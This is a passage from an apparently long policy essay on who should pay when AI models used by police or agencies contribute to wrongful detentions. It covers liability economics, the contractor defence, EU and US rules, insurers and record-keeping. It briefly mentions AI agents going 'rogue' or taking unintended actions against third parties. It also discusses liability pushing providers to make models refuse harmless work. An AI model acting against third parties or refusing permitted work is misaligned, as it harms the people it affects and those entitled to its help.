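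A strictly liable provider would also run the test, because it would otherwise owe the whole million. It would still pay $500,000 a year for the remaining detentions, but the agency's check would halve that amount. The provider could make the check a condition of service and take, say, $200,000 off its price to persuade the agency. The check would cost the agency $150,000, so each side would come out $50,000 ahead. The total would return to $600,000. Strict liability works better than negligence here because it gives the provider a financial reason to care about what its customer does.

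*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when the maker of a gun or a lawnmower should pay for harm its customers do to other people. If customers can pay for the harm in full, only they should be liable. They'll use the product carefully, and they'll pay extra for a safer one because it reduces what they can expect to owe. In the example, an agency that bore the whole loss would check dates of birth and would then be willing to pay up to $250,000 for a test that costs the provider $200,000.

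If customers can't pay in full, Hay and Spier recommend residual liability, under which the customer pays as much as it can and the maker pays the rest. The customer still takes less care than it should, but the maker designs a safer product, and the price rises to reflect the harm, so people don't buy too much of it. They note in a footnote that similar results hold for customers who have plenty of money but are unlikely to be held responsible, a description that fits a federal agency quite well.

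AI models differ from lawnmowers in ways that mostly strengthen the case for putting liability on the maker. Hay and Spier assume that a maker can't see or control how customers behave after the sale. A company that hosts its own model can often see much of what its customers do with it, and can refuse to serve a customer that skips the check. But a provider in Anthropic's position with Claude Gov can't do either, so residual liability would raise the provider's price without giving it much influence over the agency.

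Hay and Spier also assume that safety adds a fixed amount to the cost of each item, as a better blade guard does. But correcting a model costs about the same whether one agency uses it or a hundred. With two identical agencies, the provider's test still costs $200,000, while two sets of checks cost $300,000, so the provider becomes the least-cost avoider. A $1 million correction would be worth making if five careful agencies would each avoid $250,000 of harm, but no single agency would pay for it. They could share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay. A provider liable for the harm at all five would have an incentive to make the correction without the agencies having to agree on how to share the cost.

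Residual liability works less well when customers differ and the maker can't tell them apart. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. Everyone should have the product, since each buyer values it at more than the cost of making it plus the harm they cause. But if the maker pays for the harm, it has to charge everyone $13, so the harmless buyers leave and the price rises to $310.

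Something similar could happen if a provider charged careful and careless police departments the same price. The careful ones would pay for the others' wrongful arrests, and might stop using the tool. This is another reason to keep records of whether officers opened the source files, because a provider with those records can charge careful departments less.

Hay and Spier also ask how far along the supply chain liability should go, but leave the question open. Their example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for which Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, fuel from a petrol station and a rented truck. In the detention case, the software firm deals with the police directly, so it can make the check a condition of service. The firm is therefore a better fit than the model's maker for liability for careless use, but the maker is the better fit when the harm comes from the model confusing names.

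### What the example leaves out

The calculations assume that everyone who is wrongly detained collects full damages. In practice many never sue, and some don't know that AI was involved. The test costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so a strictly liable provider runs it only if people collect damages for at least 40% of the detentions. Paying the agency to make its check is worthwhile for the provider only if people collect for at least 60%. Fewer than one in ten of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud shared in the state's settlement. At that rate, none of the rules above would make either side careful.

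Economists' standard answer is to multiply the damages. If one victim in four collects, an award of four times the harm restores the incentive to take care. But courts rarely calculate punitive damages this way, and the Federal Tort Claims Act bars them against the United States.

A negligence rule also works only if a court can tell whether the provider ran its test and whether the officer compared the dates of birth. Under strict liability, the court only has to know that the detention was wrongful and that the model helped cause it. But the provider still needs to see whether the agency is doing its part.

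The most doubtful assumption is that the provider is free to bargain. An any-lawful-use term could prevent it from requiring the check. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic also suggests that a provider could lose much more than one contract if it insists on restrictions. Making a company liable for how an agency uses its model while forbidding it to set conditions on that use would be a poor arrangement. If the government wants to use a model without conditions, it should accept liability for the results, or at least promise to cover the provider's losses.

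### Does the contractor defence make economic sense?

The majority in *Boyle* expected contractors to pass the cost of liability on to the government. The majority also thought a liable contractor might refuse to follow the military's specifications or turn down government work altogether (Moore, 1994, *The Third Circuit Expands the Government Contractor Defense to Include Nonmilitary Contractors*).

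The subtitle of a 1991 article on the government contractor defence by the legal scholars Ronald Cass and Clayton Gillette, "Contractual Allocation of Public Risk", suggests that it is more useful to start from the contract between the government and its contractor. The two can agree on who should bear a risk and adjust the price. But the people at risk aren't party to the contract. If the agency is immune and the law protects the contractor too, the two can leave the whole loss with the person harmed, and neither has to pay the other to bear it.

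The case for the defence is strongest when the government chose the feature that caused the harm. If a well-informed official orders a vendor to remove a filter, the vendor's only remaining choice is whether to refuse the work. Volokh, writing for the Reason Foundation, thinks protecting the contractor is good policy in such cases but may go too far when the contractor was simply sloppy.

Even in the stronger case, there's a respectable argument for liability. A vendor that expected to pay for false matches would charge more for a system without the filter, and the official would then have to decide whether the extra leads were worth the price. The majority in *Boyle* treated that kind of price increase as a harm to the government. But if nobody can sue the agency, the higher price may be the only way it ever pays for the harm. Moore opposes extending the defence to civilian contracts because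 doing so would leave many victims without a remedy under state law.

Protecting contractors regardless of who made the decision is much harder to justify. After Hurricane Katrina, senators proposed a Gulf Coast Recovery Act, which never became law. It would have presumed that the defence applied to any disaster contractor whose work the Army Corps of Engineers certified as necessary, and an injured person could have overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer pointed out that a company clearing debris chooses whether to pay for experienced drivers and well-maintained trucks. If it owes nothing to the people its trucks hit, it has less reason to do so.

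A provider makes the same kind of choice when it decides how many pairs of similar records to test. If the law protected the provider however many pairs it tested, and the agency was also immune, the number of detentions in the example would return to ten a year.

### Would taxpayers end up paying?

Taxpayers would, to a large extent, pay for liability, because vendors include the expected cost of lawsuits in their prices. Law360 reports that the Supreme Court's GEO ruling is already changing how contractors price risk on federal work. In the example, taxpayers would pay about $600,000 a year, with $450,000 in the provider's price and $150,000 in officers' time. Without liability, they would pay nothing, and ten people would bear $1 million in losses. The public benefits from the policing, so it's fair for the public to pay for policing mistakes, and liability would make those mistakes less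 frequent.

The better objection is that lawsuits are expensive. Hay and Spier leave legal costs out of their calculations and warn that liability makes sense only if it does enough good to justify them. In the example, moving from no liability to the best outcome saves $400,000 a year and leaves 2.5 claims a year to resolve. If the lawyers and experts on both sides cost more than $160,000 per claim, the saving disappears. A contested trial about how a model works could easily cost that much, although most claims would settle. A fixed schedule of payments for wrongful detentions would be much cheaper to run, and the provider would still have a reason to take care if it had to fund the payments and the amounts were high enough.

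Holding vendors liable could also encourage agencies to build their own systems. Volokh notes that stricter rules for contractors than for the government can make outsourcing look artificially expensive. An immune agency could download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it without a vendor. It might have good reasons to do so, such as secrecy, but if it only wanted to avoid a vendor's price, no liable party would be left to test the system. The obvious remedy is to reduce the agency's immunity for careless use, so that building and buying a system carry similar legal risks.

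### Would models refuse too much, or vendors leave?

A provider that pays for wrongful arrests but gets nothing when the police catch burglars has a reason to make its model too cautious. For example, it could make the model refuse to summarise any file in which two people share a surname. Suppose this restriction would prevent the last $250,000 of harm but deprive the detectives of $400,000 worth of useful work. But an agency that understood the restriction would want $400,000 off the price, so the provider would lose money by imposing it.

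That reasoning works only if the agency can find out before buying a model what it refuses to do, which usually requires a trial on the agency's own files. It also works less well if police departments are a tiny part of the provider's business, because the provider's simplest way to avoid the risk is then to stop serving them.

Some companies have stopped supplying facial recognition to police, though mainly for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Amazon stopped letting police use its own. Police could still buy the technology from specialist firms. If fear of lawsuits drove out large AI providers in the same way, the remaining vendors might have too little money to pay a large judgment. Shavell showed in 1986 that such "judgment-proof" parties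 take too little care, since they can't lose more than they have. A rule that makes vendors liable should therefore require them to carry insurance or prove that they can pay.

Vaccines are the best example of liability shrinking a market. In the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making the whooping-cough vaccine as lawsuits multiplied, and prices rose sharply. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates people without requiring proof of fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and the tax doesn't depend on how careful a particular manufacturer is.

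Companies also have an interest in exaggerating the danger. Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer would want evidence that too few qualified firms are competing for government work, or that the insurance market has failed, before Congress protects any company. Contractors told the Senate that they needed protection after Katrina, but some of them had already started work without it. One executive said his firm was working "on little more than a handshake".

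By that test, AI companies haven't shown much need for protection from ordinary claims. The Department of War easily found other model-makers when Anthropic refused its terms. The insurance market is more worrying, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers have begun writing AI exclusions into their policies.

### Do agencies respond to money?

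The calculations assume that an agency, like a business, wants to keep its costs down. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that this is a mistake, because governments respond to votes, not dollars. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages, but an elected official who orders a popular crackdown may gain votes from it, while taxpayers pay the damages years later. Levinson concluded that making governments pay for constitutional violations might not deter them properly and could even have perverse effects.

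Defenders of government liability reply that damages also create political pressure, because money a city spends on judgments can't go to parks, roads or tax cuts, and voters may notice. That's plausible for a small city that suddenly owes millions, but much less so for a federal agency facing one $100,000 claim.

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, examined 81 American police agencies and found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that people recovered in civil rights suits against the police between 2006 and 2011. Individual officers almost never paid anything, even when juries had awarded punitive damages against them. So the risk of having to pay damages probably gives officers little reason to take care, although being sued is unpleasant in other ways.

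In a second study, from 2016, Schwartz asked which public account the money came from in about 100 cities, counties and states. Some governments paid from central funds, at no cost to the police. Others charged the police budget, but a department that went over its allowance could sometimes get more from the city, and one that stayed under it couldn't always keep the difference.

In the example, suppose the agency alone is liable but its managers feel only part of the cost of the harm. The check costs $150,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so they'll order it only if they feel at least 30% of the cost of that harm. A police chief whose department pays nothing towards settlements feels none of it. A city could change this by charging settlements to the unit that made the mistake and letting the unit keep part of what it saves. This reform is cheap, but it could also tempt a department to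 cut training to pay settlements.

Levinson's argument strengthens the case for making providers liable as well as agencies. It also suggests that providers can do more by restricting access to their product than by offering discounts. Detectives who don't care about the city's budget may care a great deal about losing a system they use every day. They would also be directly affected by a product that withholds a suspect's name until an officer has opened both records.

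### What have insurers done?

Many small and medium-sized American cities buy liability insurance for their police or join a pool with other cities. Insurers respond to financial incentives and can pass them on in a form that officials understand. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), the legal scholar John Rappaport drew on interviews with people in the insurance industry and found that insurers wrote model policies, trained officers, inspected departments, and sometimes pressed cities to discipline or dismiss particular officers.

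Two cases show how much influence insurers can have. In 2010 Maywood, California, disbanded its police department after losing its insurance, largely because of claims against the police. The police in St. Ann, Missouri, were known for high-speed chases that had injured several people. According to a 2022 *Washington Post* investigation, the chief stopped allowing chases over minor offences after the city's insurers threatened to withdraw coverage.

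These examples don't show how much insurers reduce misconduct in general. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have argued that insurers usually do less to prevent harm than their admirers suppose, because they often lack the information or the incentive. Insurance can even make a department less careful if its premium doesn't depend on its conduct. The largest cities generally insure themselves, as does the federal government, so no outside company is pressing them to change. But the small departments that do buy insurance are the least able to test an AI model themselves, so an insurer's advice is more valuable to them.

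Insurers have spread safety practices in other industries too. Trout and colleagues write that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and that researchers who pooled malpractice claims helped doctors sharply reduce deaths. The report's contributors include people from insurance companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its lead author works for a company that insures AI, so its optimism about what insurance can do is to be expected.

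Even so, it identifies a serious obstacle. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. The report therefore recommends that insurers exclude losses they can't yet cover safely, such as those caused by failures by upstream model providers. A city whose policy has that exclusion might be covered when an officer ignores a warning, but not when the model confuses two people who share a surname. Only the provider can fix that fault, so it makes sense for the provider to insure against it.

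AI also changes too quickly for insurers to set prices from past claims. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results instead, and this could work for the people who review a model's answers as well as for the model. A police department whose officers catch most of the false matches planted to test them is a much better risk than one whose officers miss them, and an insurer could charge it a lower premium before either department made a wrongful arrest.

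## Which rules have been enacted or proposed?

Legislatures can make an immune agency pay and can give the detained man a claim, which an insurer can't do even if it charges a careless police department more. The European Union has divided duties between AI providers and deployers, and from December 9 it will let some injured people sue the makers of defective software. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, and most of the bills before it would make developers liable and leave agencies' immunity in place.

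### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include several that police use, such as tools for judging the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation. Under Article 16, the provider must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee it, write instructions, and show that the system meets the rules before selling it.

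Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous. Wang notes that the deployer decides how to organise its own staff for this. For example, if the instructions call for comparing dates of birth, the police decide who compares them. Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a face-recognition search of recorded images. That rule would have helped Robert Williams in Detroit, but it doesn't cover written summaries.

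Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a public body to assess how most high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before it first uses them. The body must identify who could be harmed and what it will do if that happens. A police force, for example, would have to plan how to respond to a wrongful arrest before using a system that could lead to one.

A deployer can also become a provider. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it to link suspects across files could take on all the provider's duties, even though it can't retrain the model. The original maker must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn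 its system into a high-risk one. That exception is too generous, because one sentence in the maker's terms could leave the police with the duties but without the information needed to fulfil them.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if the user is a contractor. It would not cover a European equivalent of Claude Gov. If the same system also helped with ordinary policing, the Act would cover that use.

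These duties don't bind police forces yet. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU delayed them through a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement. The new date is December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported when negotiators reached the deal. The original Act also gave many older systems used by public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

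Even then, the Act won't provide for compensation. A person can complain to a regulator and ask the deployer to explain certain decisions, and each country chooses whether to fine its own public bodies. Compensation has to come from other laws, such as the EU's 2016 directive on police data, which requires member states to let people recover damages from the authority that processed their data unlawfully. Merging two men's records could well breach the directive's rule that police data be accurate.

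### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It settles an old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the maker's servers. A provider in Europe therefore can't avoid product liability by calling a hosted model a service. Information still isn't a product, so a provider could argue, as an American vendor might, that a wrong summary is only bad information.

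The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. Gathering proof should also become easier, because someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

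A claimant can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component. A company whose model is inside a software firm's product would usually count as a component manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative is liable too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back into use counts as its manufacturer. An agency that only uses the product isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against it depends on national law. When several companies are liable, each owes the victim the full amount and can then seek the others' shares from them. A mistake by an agency's officer wouldn't reduce what the provider owes.

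The directive probably doesn't cover the loss of the man in the cell, though it would otherwise help him a great deal. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. That list doesn't include a week in jail or a missed benefit payment. A patient injured by a faulty model in a public hospital has a much better claim.

The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to help people prove fault-based claims against providers and deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. One of these gaps affects the detained man, since nothing at EU level now makes it easier to prove that the police or their vendor were careless.

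### Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including in decisions about essential government services. But it defined a deployer as someone "doing business" in Colorado, so it was doubtful whether the state's own agencies counted.

The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement is a narrower law on automated decisions that starts on January 1, 2027. When someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, the new law appears to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. It doesn't seem to create a new claim for damages, so an injured person would still need another law to overcome an agency's immunity.

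A model that confuses people with the same surname could misidentify members of some ethnic groups much more often, because those groups share far fewer surnames than others. That might support a discrimination claim, even though the confusion isn't discrimination in itself.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed liability proposal in Congress is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. It would let people sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also make the developer strictly liable for a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous, even when the customer misuses it in a foreseeable way. Victims wouldn't need a contract with the developer to sue. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so it covers the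 harm from a week in jail much better than the European directive does.

Its rules for deployers are much weaker. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the product or causes the harm by intentionally using it contrary to its intended use. An officer who carelessly treats "possible match" as proof has probably done neither. If a developer doesn't specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the market the developer targeted, so a company that sells to police departments couldn't dismiss policing as misuse.

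The AI LEAD Act is unclear about whether agencies are deployers. Only a "person" can be a developer or deployer, and the bill defines the word to include "any government entity". In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Congress had waived federal immunity through similar wording in a credit-reporting law, which allowed suits against any "person" and defined the word to include government agencies. But a deployer under the bill must use the product for "personal or commercial use" or for use by a third party, and a burglary investigation is neither personal nor commercial. Because courts require a waiver of immunity to be unmistakable, the government would have a good argument that the bill doesn't waive it.

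States would also have immunity as a defence. The bill relies on Congress's power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court held in *Seminole Tribe v. Florida* (1996) that Congress can't use that power to remove a state's immunity. Cities don't have this immunity, but they could still argue that police work isn't commercial use. If the sponsors want the bill to cover government, they should add "official use" to the definition and an explicit waiver.

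The drafting is also poor where both sides are at fault. Each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that it caused. Joint and several liability normally lets the victim collect the full amount from either party, but liability for a portion limits what each party owes to its own share. Courts would have to decide which one Congress intended.

The bill would let a victim collect the developer's share from the deployer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm". A city that counted as a deployer might then have to pay for the mistakes of a vendor with a good legal defence. The city could seek repayment from the developer, including legal fees, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's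 liability. A cap of twelve months' fees could be one such term. Since the claim would arise under federal law, a vendor couldn't use the Boyle defence, though it might still use Yearsley.

The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

### Liability for what a model does by itself

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes this as an "ambitious liability regime." Targeted News Service reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the bill on December 2. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of three serious federal bills on advanced AI, but say that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

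This rule fits the UK AI Security Institute's test. If the attack had cost the software project's maintainer money, the maintainer might not have had to prove that anyone was careless. But the rule fits the detention badly, because the model gave a wrong answer and the officer made the arrest. The developer would argue that its model took no action against the man.

On this description, the bill would make developers liable, not the agencies that use their models. An agency that switched off a model's filters and connected it to the internet would keep whatever immunity it has now, while the developer might have to pay for the harm. That seems unfair unless the developer can refuse such arrangements or charge for the risk. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' summary of an earlier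 outline emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Penalties could make developers more careful, but they go to the government, not the victim. The bill would at least let states keep stronger laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Some senators want to go further and make both makers and users liable under civil and criminal law (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). But they were concerned about companies whose AI agents go rogue, and "users" in that debate doesn't necessarily include the government.

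Liability has support from both parties. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which Eastland expects to cause conflict over who pays. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Victims could be worse off if this replaced a useful state law without giving them a right to sue.

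### Proposals to protect developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). It mainly concerns mistakes made when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI for their clients. Detectives probably don't count as licensed professionals in this sense. The bill reflects the same idea as the learned intermediary doctrine for prescription drugs. Publishing a model's specifications helps an expert decide whether to trust it, so this shield is more reasonable than one with no conditions.

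The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect the makers of the most advanced models from claims over "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a company would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or meet an alternative condition, such as reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A federal agreement could therefore limit claims by people in Illinois, who would have no say in its terms. The bill concerns disasters, so it wouldn't affect a claim over one wrongful arrest.

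Neither proposal waives a government's immunity. If a legislature protects the developer while the agency is already immune, the injured person may have nobody to sue.

### Five ways to divide liability

Legislators have options beyond these bills. The table compares five broader designs for assigning responsibility when both a provider and an agency may have contributed to harm.

| Design | Compensation | Care by provider | Care by agency | Feasibility |
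|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays first and recovers from the vendor | Good, from a defendant the victim can easily find | Weak unless the agency pursues the vendor | Good if its own budget pays | Requires agencies to give up immunity |
| Provider is strictly liable | Good if the victim knows AI was involved and the provider can pay | Strong | Depends on what the provider can demand | Possible without a waiver of immunity, but companies would resist |
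| Joint and several liability with contribution | Full payment from either side | Strong | Weak if the agency is immune | Familiar to courts, though many states have limited it |
| Liability follows control of each safeguard | Uneven, because the victim must identify who controlled what | Good, unless it can escape by giving up control | Good if the victim can sue it | Close to existing negligence law, but needs detailed records |
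| No-fault compensation fund | Fast but often modest | Depends on who pays into the fund | Depends on who pays into the fund | Needs a new law and a source of money |

The case for making the agency pay first is that a wrongly detained man knows who locked him up but may never learn which company's model was involved. The agency has the contract, the case file and lawyers, so it is much better placed to pursue the vendor. But it may not do so, because a liability cap may make the claim hardly worth bringing, and the officials who chose the product may not want a trial about why they chose it. British taxpayers, for example, compensated victims of the Post Office's Horizon software while Fujitsu, its supplier, waited for an inquiry. A statute could override the caps and charge the agency's own budget for whatever it fails to recover. Persuading Congress to waive immunity would be harder, although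 a narrow waiver for wrongful detentions and benefit denials would cost much less than a general one.

Strict liability for the provider avoids that dispute, and the worked example of the test and the date-of-birth check showed that it can make the provider attend to an immune agency's behaviour. Some supporters would extend it beyond defective products. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, and that tort law already has a category for such activities. That category traditionally covers activities like blasting, which stay dangerous even when done carefully. Porcaro's argument is plausible for an agent that can break into other companies' computers, but not for summarising a burglary file, because an officer can make that fairly safe by reading the originals.

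Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises three objections to strict liability: it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' business. The open-source objection is the most serious here, because a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't see what a police force does with it or insist on an identity check. The last objection is less troubling for government work, because if the provider replaced the software firm between it and the police, one company would be responsible for both the warning and the screen that should display it.

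Joint and several liability works best when nobody can separate the causes. If the agency's software cuts a file in half and the model then merges two people, the man can collect in full from either the agency or the provider, and they divide the damages between themselves. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, takes this approach. According to the group's one-page summary, each party's final share would depend on its actual contribution to the harm. But if the agency is immune, the provider can't recover the agency's share and pays for both. A legislature could let the provider claim contribution from the agency while keeping the agency immune from victims' claims. It would be odd for the agency to be liable to a company but not to the man it jailed, but this would restore some of its incentive to take care.

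Making liability follow control is the fairest of the five in principle. A company that runs a filter would be liable if it fails, and an agency that orders the filter removed would be liable for the removal. The EU AI Act and GSA's abandoned four roles already list many of the tasks that would need to be assigned. But a provider could escape liability by handing over every control it can, as a company in Anthropic's position with Claude Gov nearly has. One solution would be to hold the provider responsible for every safeguard until the agency has been honestly warned of the risk and accepts responsibility in writing. The provider would always be responsible for the training, because nobody else can do it. This still wouldn't settle who is liable for a fault in how two parts fit together, so the law would need a default, such as equal shares.

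A compensation fund would help people whose losses are too small to attract a lawyer. The man would show that the detention was wrongful and that AI contributed, without a trial about training data. However, legislatures tend to set low payments. Federal law pays people wrongly convicted of federal crimes at most $50,000 for each year in prison, or double that for those under sentence of death. At the ordinary rate, a week comes to less than $1,000, a small fraction of what Detroit paid Williams for a shorter detention. A fund would also improve safety only if each provider's and agency's contributions rose with its record of claims.

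The Future of Life Institute's other model bill would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence or a defect, only for catastrophic harms. This is a sensible limit, but it leaves out almost everyone whom an agency wrongly detains or denies a benefit. For those people, the most promising approach is for the agency to pay first and then divide the cost with the vendor according to who controlled each safeguard. Victims get paid without having to investigate the technology, and the agency and the vendor both still have a reason to take care. A city can adopt much of this by contract, but a federal agency needs Congress to act.

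### Which records would these designs need?

To divide liability for the arrest, a court would need logs of the detectives' prompts and the model's outputs. It would also need to know which version of the model, filters and standing instructions was running that day. A record of overrides would show what appeared on the officer's screen, whether the officer opened the source files, and how often officers rejected the model's outputs. Copies of written warnings would show who knew about the confusion of surnames and whom they had told. Wang similarly argues that a record should show which action an AI system took, which policy applied and who reviewed it.

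Some designs need much less than this. A fund could pay the man if the arrest report said that officers had used an AI model and the agency later admitted the mistake. The fund would need logs and version numbers only to set contributions. If the agency pays first, the full record matters when it seeks repayment from the vendor. Strict liability requires proof that the model's output contributed to the arrest, and version records to connect that output to a defect. The provider would also want the override record to set its prices.

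Under joint and several liability, the provider and the agency need all four kinds of record to divide the loss, but the man can collect before they do. If liability instead depends on who controlled each safeguard, missing records could defeat his claim. That rule therefore also requires a dated list of who could switch each safeguard on or off, signed by both sides whenever it changes. A party that fails to keep its part of the record should have to prove its safeguard was working.

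The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Six months is too short, because someone can file a claim against the United States two years after an injury. The AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits for four years from discovery of the harm and its cause, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability proposal would allow them for six years from discovery of the injury. An agency should keep the logs behind an arrest or a benefit denial until the time to sue has passed. Keeping every request for that long would store sensitive details about many innocent people, so agencies could delete requests earlier if they didn't contribute to a decision.

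In ordinary policing, the agency should hold the logs and override records, because they contain case files. The provider should keep a working copy of every model version it supplied, and each side should keep its own copy of the warnings. Either might be tempted to edit its records after an arrest goes wrong. As a simple protection, the agency could send the provider a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The provider couldn't read the log from the hash, but could later use it to prove that someone had changed the log.

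### Who should hold classified records?

Secrecy makes all of this harder, because the government can refuse to produce evidence that would endanger national security. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act after a military plane testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia. The Air Force withheld its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld its claim of secrecy without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and revealed very little about the equipment.

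Secrecy can also prevent a court from dividing liability between an agency and its contractor. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the contractors' defence depended on state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they stood because no court could decide who was right. In a classified case, the party that pays the victim first will probably bear the whole loss, even if the law entitles it to contribution from the other.

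An agency's inspector general would be a better choice to keep the logs, including risk scores from tools like Claude Gov, than the programme office that bought the model or the provider. The programme office shouldn't be the only custodian of the records, and the provider may not be allowed to see them. Inspectors general have security clearances and investigate their own agencies with some independence. The provider could keep the hashes, along with a copy of each model version on a classified system. After a complaint, a judge could examine the records in private and release a summary of who controlled the safeguard that failed.

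Inspectors general aren't fully independent, though. President Trump removed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A statute should require a second copy of the records outside the executive branch, perhaps with a court that already handles classified surveillance cases. Intelligence agencies would object that every extra copy increases the risk of theft, which is a fair reason to store only the records behind decisions that affect particular people.
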